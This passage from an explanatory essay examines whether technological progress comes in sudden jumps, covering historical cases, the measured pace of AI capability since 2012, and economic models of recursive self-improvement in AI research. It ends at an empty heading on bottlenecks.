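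Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes large ones much harder to find where progress is fast. A doubling equals about 700 years of progress at 0.1 percent a year, but only about two years at 40 percent. A field improving by 40 percent a year would have to improve by a factor of about 400 trillion in one step to produce a hundred-year jump.

### How steady progress made a record jump

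The Atlantic flight of 1919 shows how gradual improvement can cause a sudden change. By 1909 the Blue Riband, the unofficial record for the fastest regular crossing by a passenger liner, stood at about 26 knots. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had about the same top speed but could fly only a few hundred feet. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots.

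A straight line between the two aircraft speeds rises by 5 knots a year. This is rough, because it compares a top speed with an average one, but it shows why the record jumped. Aircraft got steadily faster for sixteen years, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one of them could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. That flight added all the accumulated gains to the record in one day, quadrupling it. If the ocean had been narrow enough for the aircraft of 1909 to cross, the record would only have doubled, based on the line's speed of 56 knots for that year. Grace estimates that if the Wright aircraft could have crossed in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

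The missile of 1957 worked in a similar way, but its range and speed were linked by physics. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must be moving fast enough to reach its target when its engines stop. If one ignores air resistance and the Earth's curvature, the horizontal speed it needs to travel a distance d, at the angle that requires the least energy, is

v = √(g·d/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this is about 7,000 knots, more than twenty times the speed of the airliner that held the record in 1945. Anyone who saw that rockets were gaining range could therefore have predicted that the first one to cross an ocean would break the speed record by a huge margin. Some jumps are predictable by people who watch the right trend, which in these two cases was range rather than speed.

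### Jumps and changes of pace

Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries current without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year until about the time of the 1987 discovery, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

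Part of the pattern may come from the method. If growth speeds up twentyfold, the first year at the new rate contains twenty years of earlier progress, and the formula above gives a jump of 19 years even though progress was continuous. A change in the rate of progress can therefore look like a sudden jump when measurements are far apart. Grace's inference also has clear exceptions. For example, the height of Egyptian pyramids rose from 62.5 metres for Djoser's to 146.5 metres in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

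### Famous inventions that did not jump

Several inventions often called revolutionary produced no clear jump in the measures AI Impacts tried. The real price of books fell sharply after Gutenberg, but it had fallen by a similar amount not long before, apparently because paper replaced parchment. Those early prices are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* finds a clearer change in the growth of book output, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. This agrees with the evidence in the section on printing.

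Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for separating cotton from its seeds, is often said to have created the cotton economy of the American South and prolonged slavery there. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. But American cotton output was growing just as fast before 1793 as after it. Most plantations had a copy of the gin within five years, though some kept using older foot-powered gins for at least another sixty. Whitney's gin may still have been important, since the older machines might not have been able to sustain that growth.

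Penicillin was widely used early on to treat syphilis, but it did not cause an abrupt drop in American deaths from the disease. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. An effective drug already existed, and penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less unpleasant to take. This result covers only syphilis, and a study of infected wounds might have found something different.

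In a 2012 competition, the image-recognition program AlexNet, whose later influence on AI is discussed in the next section, mislabelled 16.4 percent of images. Every entry in previous years had mislabelled at least 25 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it 3 to 6 years ahead of the trend, depending on how the errors are scaled, though the competition was only two years old and there was hardly a trend to compare it with. In a field improving this quickly, a program could be very important without being close to a hundred-year jump.

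### A separate estimate from 50 technologies

In *Added techprior database*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) tried to avoid favouring technologies that might have jumped by taking 50 from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read about each and judged whether its progress had been abrupt. He thought that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24 percent) had big jumps, including aviation, radar, transistors and printing.

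Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or about 8 percent. He also found that the big jumps since 1750 came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if the technology was older. From this he inferred that a technology that has a big jump at some point has roughly a 1 percent chance of one each year.

His sample is less biased than AI Impacts' but his judgements are more subjective, and he acknowledges that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many. The result also depends heavily on his guess of one-third. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, which would suggest a rate closer to 40 percent, though eight is a very small sample. Broad categories such as aviation also contain many separate trends, so they have many chances to include a jump. Together,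 the two studies support the claim that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare, but they cannot give a reliable figure for any particular technology.

### What a technical jump leaves out

A jump in a technical measure may have little effect on society. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay cables, including the second transatlantic telegraph cable. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city and did not change the course of the war. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

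The effect can also come long after the jump. Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight showed that it was possible to cross the Atlantic by air, but hardly anyone could do it yet. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight*, the first regular service by landplane carried 12 passengers in 1945, and 312,000 people crossed by air in 1950. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* says liner services began to decline in the 1950s, and AirlineRatings' *How The Jet Airliner Eclipsed Ocean Liners* describes an almost immediate effect on shipping once jets entered service in 1958. The turning point for the liner companies therefore came about forty years after Alcock and Brown's flight.

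Even the atomic bomb's social effects are harder to measure than its power. Japan announced its surrender six days after Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had also declared war that week, and historians still disagree about whether the bombings or the declaration mattered more. The bomb's later effect on relations between the great powers depended on missiles, alliances and government decisions, which could not be predicted from its relative effectiveness of 4,500.

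Gradual technical progress can also come as a shock to a society. Western shipbuilders had been improving steam warships for decades when an American squadron entered Edo Bay in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. Few people in Japan had seen such ships. The shogun's government, which had ruled for two and a half centuries, fell within fifteen years.

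## Candidate turning points in AI since 2012

AI companies release their systems on known days, so recent AI history is much easier to date than the start of farming or of economic growth in England. The six turning points people name most often all involve neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called parameters.

| Candidate | What was new | What was already in place | What moved |
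|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | a large network, trained on graphics chips, that labelled photographs | networks of this type, from the 1980s; ImageNet, over a million labelled photographs | errors in image recognition |
| Transformer, 2017 | a network that processes all the words in a passage together | "attention", a way of weighing which words matter to one another, from 2014 | translation quality, cost of training |
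| GPT-3, 2020 | over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2; an ability to pick up tasks from a few examples | the transformer; text from the web | length of task, from about 2 seconds to 9 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | a free chat page | the GPT-3.5 models; training on human ratings of answers | number of users |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | models that work through a problem at length before answering | prompts asking for step-by-step answers; training by trial and error | scores in mathematics and programming |
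| Agents, 2026 | hours of work on a computer with little supervision | reasoning models; tools for running code | length of task, revenue |

All six built on earlier work, and rivals were often close. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland won image-recognition contests in 2011 with networks similar to AlexNet, also run on graphics chips. AlexNet was only 3 to 6 years ahead of its trend, and without it another such network would probably have beaten the ImageNet record soon afterwards. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after the first ones from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. DeepSeek's model scored higher than OpenAI's o1-preview in data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. This is weak evidence of independent invention because DeepSeek, like the Soviet bomb project, already knew that the approach worked.

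ChatGPT brought AI to many more people but did not make it more capable. Epoch AI dates the first GPT-3.5 model to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and no model scored higher on Epoch's capabilities index until GPT-4 in March 2023. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, and people recognised the change within weeks. The transformer did make AI more capable, but its importance was less visible to the public. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, presented it as a better way to translate, and few people outside the field heard of it for years.

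The first reasoning models did set a record on Epoch's index, at 136.6 against 130 for the previous best. Other leading models were gaining about 6.4 points a year, and the old record was twelve weeks old. In the AI Impacts formula from the previous section, the jump was

J = (136.6 − 130)/6.4 − 0.23 ≈ 0.8 years

This is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump.

### The streams behind the releases

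*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation developers use to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Whether that pace changed around 2024 depends on which models one compares. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply growth of 3.9-fold a year between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. But its estimate for GPT-5, released a month later, is only about three times its estimate for GPT-4.

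Training data grew more slowly. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the Chinese model Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion in 2024. That is about 2.6-fold growth a year, though the two companies may have chosen their text very differently.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined capital spending by more than half in 2024, much of it for data centres. Data centres' electricity use rose far less steeply. The International Energy Agency (2025) estimated in *Energy and AI* that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and that their use had been growing by about 12 percent a year. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled each year, from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI.

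Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a given result requires, is the hardest stream to measure. Gundlach and colleagues review an estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill (2025) argued that part of this estimated gain arose because larger budgets and better methods arrived together, and that correcting for this might reduce the total about tenfold.

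### Whether the transformer did the work

Gundlach and colleagues investigated the source of the 22,000-fold gain by training small language models, changing one component at a time, and measuring how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Some of the improvements evidently overlapped, making them substitutes rather than complements.

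The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads words one after another. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to larger computing budgets, they projected a gap of 77 times at 2017 levels of computation and 352 times at 2023 levels.

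A difference in two exponents is enough to produce this pattern. Above a floor that no model can get below, a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation C. If the error falls as C^(−a) for the LSTM and as C^(−b) for the transformer, with b larger than a, the saving from switching to the transformer is

f(C) = k·C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. If a is 80 percent of b, for example, each hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the saving by 2.5.

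The next largest gain came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which showed that developers following earlier advice were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting this gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

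On these figures, the transformer and growing computation were complements, so the result can't be divided into a separate share for each. If computing budgets had stayed at their 2017 level, the transformer's efficiency gain would have stayed at about 77-fold. Without the transformer, developers in 2023 would have needed 352 times as much computation, a delay of about four years if computation grew 4.1-fold a year. This estimate assumes that investors would have kept paying for poorer results and that nobody would have found a substitute.

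The study projects far beyond its experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many. Few researchers have tried to get the best out of LSTMs at scale, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The gains also total 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Even so, it is good evidence against a smooth accumulation of small improvements. It also shows that measured efficiency gains depend heavily on the baseline. Growing budgets alone make recent transformers appear 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but have no such effect when the comparison is with an ordinary earlier transformer.

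### How Epoch AI dated a break to April 2024

Most tests of AI stop being useful within one to three years, because the best models come to answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines nearly 40 of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To look for a break, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set records between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted

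y(t) = a + b·t + d·(t − s)·D

Epoch fitted the equation from the first section without the level jump c, so the two lines must meet at the break date s. It tried 5,000 dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. Before that date the record rose by 8.3 points a year, and afterwards by 15.5, a ratio of 1.85 that Epoch describes as an acceleration of 90 percent.

Two standard comparisons, which penalise extra parameters, favour the broken line over a straight one by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. Both ratios are probably too high, because the comparisons count a search through 5,000 dates as one extra parameter. When Epoch randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, the broken line did better than the straight one in 80 to 90 percent of cases. The 90 percent interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date.

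OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, after the end of that interval. Taken literally, the result means that they cannot have started the acceleration. But the early date may come from the shape of the fitted line. In a later analysis with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which gained about 14.2 points a year, and to other models, which gained 6.4. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher. If one extends it backwards, the two lines cross

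4.7/(14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years

earlier, in February 2024. A method that rules out a jump has to start the steeper line months before the models that produced it. The September date has a different weakness, since Epoch did not estimate it from the scores but chose it by sorting the models into two types.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump when it fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures. It then tested how well each curve predicted scores not yet used to fit it. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best, and they showed a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data do not rule out a gradual speed-up that has no single date.

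The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to write working code, with no outside tools. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. The break may therefore be a change in what companies trained models to do as much as a change in general ability.

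*General capability*, a forum post, argues that the index's units, like those of IQ, depend on modelling assumptions, so equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability. A different but equally reasonable scale could make the same history look straighter or more sharply bent.

The estimated break was also invisible when it happened. Epoch dated it with scores up to December 2025, twenty months afterwards.

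### Time horizons and where to start counting

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with more natural units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. It reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the estimates with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table gives the doubling time for three starting years.

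| Starting year | Old tasks (days) | New tasks (days) | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 197 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

Measured growth is faster the later one starts counting, and either a break or a steady acceleration would produce this pattern. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The new set steepened it by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the January table, was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

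In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. It then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days in the January table, but the tasks were different, so the comparison does not prove that progress slowed.

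The models did much worse on tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For work that depends on judgement, the series may not have reached a turning point.

### A possible second break in October 2025

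Anthropic let METR study its internal data between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) proposes a later break. Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before on the company's own capability index (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computation does not explain this, and it attributes most of the change to the use of AI in research, which the next section examines.

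Outsiders cannot check the finding properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

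Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the newer unreleased models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and no other change of pace. The released models alone could support that reading. If he is right, the public could not have seen the change of pace in the models available to it.

Epoch AI's records for all companies are inconclusive. The best score rose by about 13 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, and by 18 a year from then until June 2026. But no model had set another record by 1 September, and including those months lowers the second rate to 13.5. A single strong release soon afterwards would raise it again.

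### Use, revenue and jobs

Success on tests does not carry over directly to work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents at the company completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That is rapid progress, but it implies that the tasks agents complete half the time would take a person a few hours at most, compared with a working week for METR's tasks.

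Naam calculates that at 80 percent success, agents can manage real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His OpenAI figure includes his correction for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Some of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled people who may not know the particular problem, and a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the test-based estimates three or four times as long as Naam's.

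Revenue has accelerated, but later than the capability index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. As with cotton in the British economy, the total can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing company makes up a rising share of it. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If Anthropic starts with 10 percent of the two companies' combined revenue and OpenAI grows 3.5-fold a year, that combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

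Ordinary firms adopted AI more gradually. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to about 9 percent by mid-2025. The Bureau began asking this question regularly only in 2023, so the survey cannot show whether ChatGPT changed the trend.

The evidence on productivity is just as mixed. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial included only 16 people, and the tools have improved greatly since.

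Studies disagree about whether employment had changed by then. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) followed Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and found almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used American payroll data and found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. That decline began around the end of 2022, well before either of the proposed breaks in capability. American interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies were already cutting back on hiring, so we can't conclude from the timing alone that ChatGPT caused the decline.

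## Self-reinforcing growth, in the world economy and in AI research

Smoothly accelerating curves fitted Epoch AI's scores nearly as well as a break in 2024 did. Such a curve can bend very sharply without any event to cause it if growth feeds on itself. The simplest equation for this kind of growth is

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here A is the thing that grows, such as a population or the ability of AI systems, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and p sets how strongly A affects its own growth. As the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the exponent decides what kind of growth results. If p is below 1, A grows more slowly than an exponential. If p is exactly 1, A grows by a fixed percentage, like money at compound interest. If p is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and A goes to infinity in a finite time. Starting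 from A₀, it does so at

t* = 1/[(p − 1)·k·A₀^(p−1)]

The table uses k = 0.1 and A₀ = 1. With p = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which reaches infinity at t = 10.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

In the last column, A takes 5 units of time to double, then 2.5, then 1.25. The same rule applies throughout, so no moment is special. A turning point defined as A reaching 10 would fall at time 9, and one defined as A reaching 100 would fall at time 9.9. At time 2, when the choice of curve would matter most to a forecaster, the three values are within about 3 percent of one another.

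No real quantity is likely to follow such a curve all the way to infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects capability to become infinite, but the equation can describe a long period of growth before it reaches some limit.

### One curve or several in world history

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population and found that the curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in the late 1960s, at about 2 percent a year, and has since fallen by more than half.

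In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) offered a mechanism for the earlier acceleration. For most of history the economy was Malthusian, so better technology meant more people, and more people have more ideas. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Population keeps up with technology, so the equation applies with p = 2. Kremer found that for most of the past million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size.

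He also found something close to a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500 the largest of these regions had the densest population and the most advanced technology, and the others also ranked broadly by size. This is what the theory predicts, but there are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

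In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) fitted a single accelerating curve with random shocks to estimates of world output over about 12,000 years. In his central estimate, output becomes infinite around 2047. He took this as a sign that the economy is unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) used several growth curves instead of one, dividing history into periods of steady growth with fairly quick transitions between them. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering and about every 900 years once they farmed, and that it now doubles roughly every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second.

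In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that the early data are too poor to choose between these accounts, and he doubted the single curve. As a rough illustration, if population estimates for the start and end of a thousand-year period could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the growth rate could be off by as much as ln(2.25)/1,000, or 0.08 percent a year. That error is as large as the growth rate implied by Hanson's doubling time for farming societies, which is only 0.077 percent a year. Even for England, economists disagree by decades about when growth began.

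Lists of milestones are even weaker evidence. *An Exploration of Historical Transitions with Simple Analogies and Empirical Event Rates* (LePoire, 2019) places six transitions at about 15,000, 5,000, 1,500, 500, 150 and 50 years ago, so that each phase lasts about a third as long as the one before. But it counts back from the present, and any series of dates that shrinks by a constant factor will converge on the date it is counted from. People also remember recent changes in more detail, so a scholar making the same kind of list in 1800 might have found history converging on 1800.

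These accounts lead to different expectations about whether growth will accelerate again. If growth has followed a single curve, a larger economy normally grows faster, and the lack of acceleration since the 1960s needs an explanation. One possible explanation, based on Kremer's mechanism, is that people began to have fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. AI might restore this feedback loop, since a company can spend its revenue on chips and use them to run more AI systems that do research.

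On Hanson's account, extending the current growth trend would not predict the next period of growth. If growth sped up by a factor of 60 to 250 again, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. However, two transitions are a very small sample for predicting a third. Garfinkel's doubts don't make another acceleration unlikely, but they mean the case for one has to rest on what AI can do. That seems right, because the historical data don't show whether growth followed a steep curve or a series of steps.

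### What AI companies measure

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now use the term *recursive self-improvement* for the underlying loop, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same faster.

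*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) presents an intelligence explosion as a practical possibility. It uses the term for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate their own research. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while new chips and factories usually take years.

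Public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic points out in *When AI builds itself*, so most of the evidence comes from inside AI companies. The figures below are from Anthropic unless the table lists another source.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | low single digits, January 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of research work that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
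| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | about 8 times as many, spring 2026 |
| How often the model chose a better research step than people did | 50%, models of 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain | – | about 4-fold, April 2026 |
| The same, in METR's survey of technical workers | – | 1.4- to 2-fold, May 2026 |

Claude "leads" a piece of work when it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues date the starting figure to March rather than February, but the rise took about half a year either way. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any bias in their ratings would affect the result.

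Research has sped up much less. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report described the company's research as significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up after October 2025 is compatible with this.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, helps to explain the difference. If a share f of the work becomes m times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

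S = 1/(1 − f + f/m)

If Claude did 26 percent of the research instantly and gave no help with the rest, S would be 1.35. If AI made half of the work ten times faster, S would be 1.8. The first figure is too low for Anthropic, since Claude also helps with work it does not lead. But both examples show that AI can take over a lot of the work before the pace doubles.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition cannot require reliability, because in October OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of much shorter research tasks.

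Some experts see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. Better chips, for example, have long run better chip-design software without setting off explosive progress. Chan and colleagues reply that AI can take over more of the work, so each advance speeds up a larger part of the process.

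### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

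All three are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They set the last number at 6.5, based on how scores on Epoch AI's capability index rise with computation. The middle number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher on the index has to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

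To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. If AI tools gave no clear benefit at the start and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is correct, each point added

ln 4/16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

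Small changes in the inputs could reverse this result. Their review includes an estimate that efficiency has recently improved tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below their 9 percent estimate of the current gain. That estimate is also an average over about a year and a half. If all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added 17 percent. On the other hand, staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's trial did. Staff labour is also only one input to research, alongside the computation used in experiments.

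A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still have a large effect. In this model, the current gain of 9 percent per point puts the product of the three numbers at about 0.56. This feedback would eventually multiply the growth from extra people and chips by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. Conversely, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that this need not happen at any particular level of capability.

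Chan and colleagues similarly judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They are more confident about what would follow full automation. Whether progress accelerated would then depend only on the return to research, which would have to be above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the return stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about 18 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

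Cunningham and colleagues' value for the same quantity lies exactly on the boundary. The two papers appeared within two weeks of each other, and their values differ because of a few uncertain historical estimates. Neither value is precise enough to show whether full automation would lead to an explosion.

### The time for one turn of the loop

These models treat improvement as continuous, but an AI company improves its systems in steps. It designs a model, trains it, tests it and uses it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can go to infinity.

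In the earlier example with p = 2, suppose that A can rise only once per unit of time, by 0.1·A². When the continuous curve reaches infinity at time 10, the stepped version has reached only 6.1. It then grows rapidly too, passing 16,000 at time 15, but it is always finite. As long as each cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles can occur before any date, and each can add only a finite amount.

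Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shorten quickly enough. Ord describes a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. If the cycles instead lasted 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total would grow without limit, and the speed would never reach infinity.

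Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten the whole cycle towards zero. Chan and colleagues report that training runs alone can take three months or more. Some parts of the cycle, such as rewriting the software around a model, are much faster, but the improvements from them probably run out if the model itself stays the same. Ord therefore considers it plausible that growth will instead be exponential at a human pace, speed up as AI takes over and shortens the cycle, become exponential again at a machine's pace, and finally level off.

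This weakens the case for a literal singularity but offers little reassurance. Even if AI made research ten times faster and then stopped speeding it up, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

Ord's results also limit what a few months of data can show. Suppose that some measure of ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite, although many economic models would imply from the same three months that it would become infinite within a finite time. Whether growth is explosive depends on how the feedback loop behaves at levels of ability that nobody has reached.

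### Bottlenecks and the replies to them

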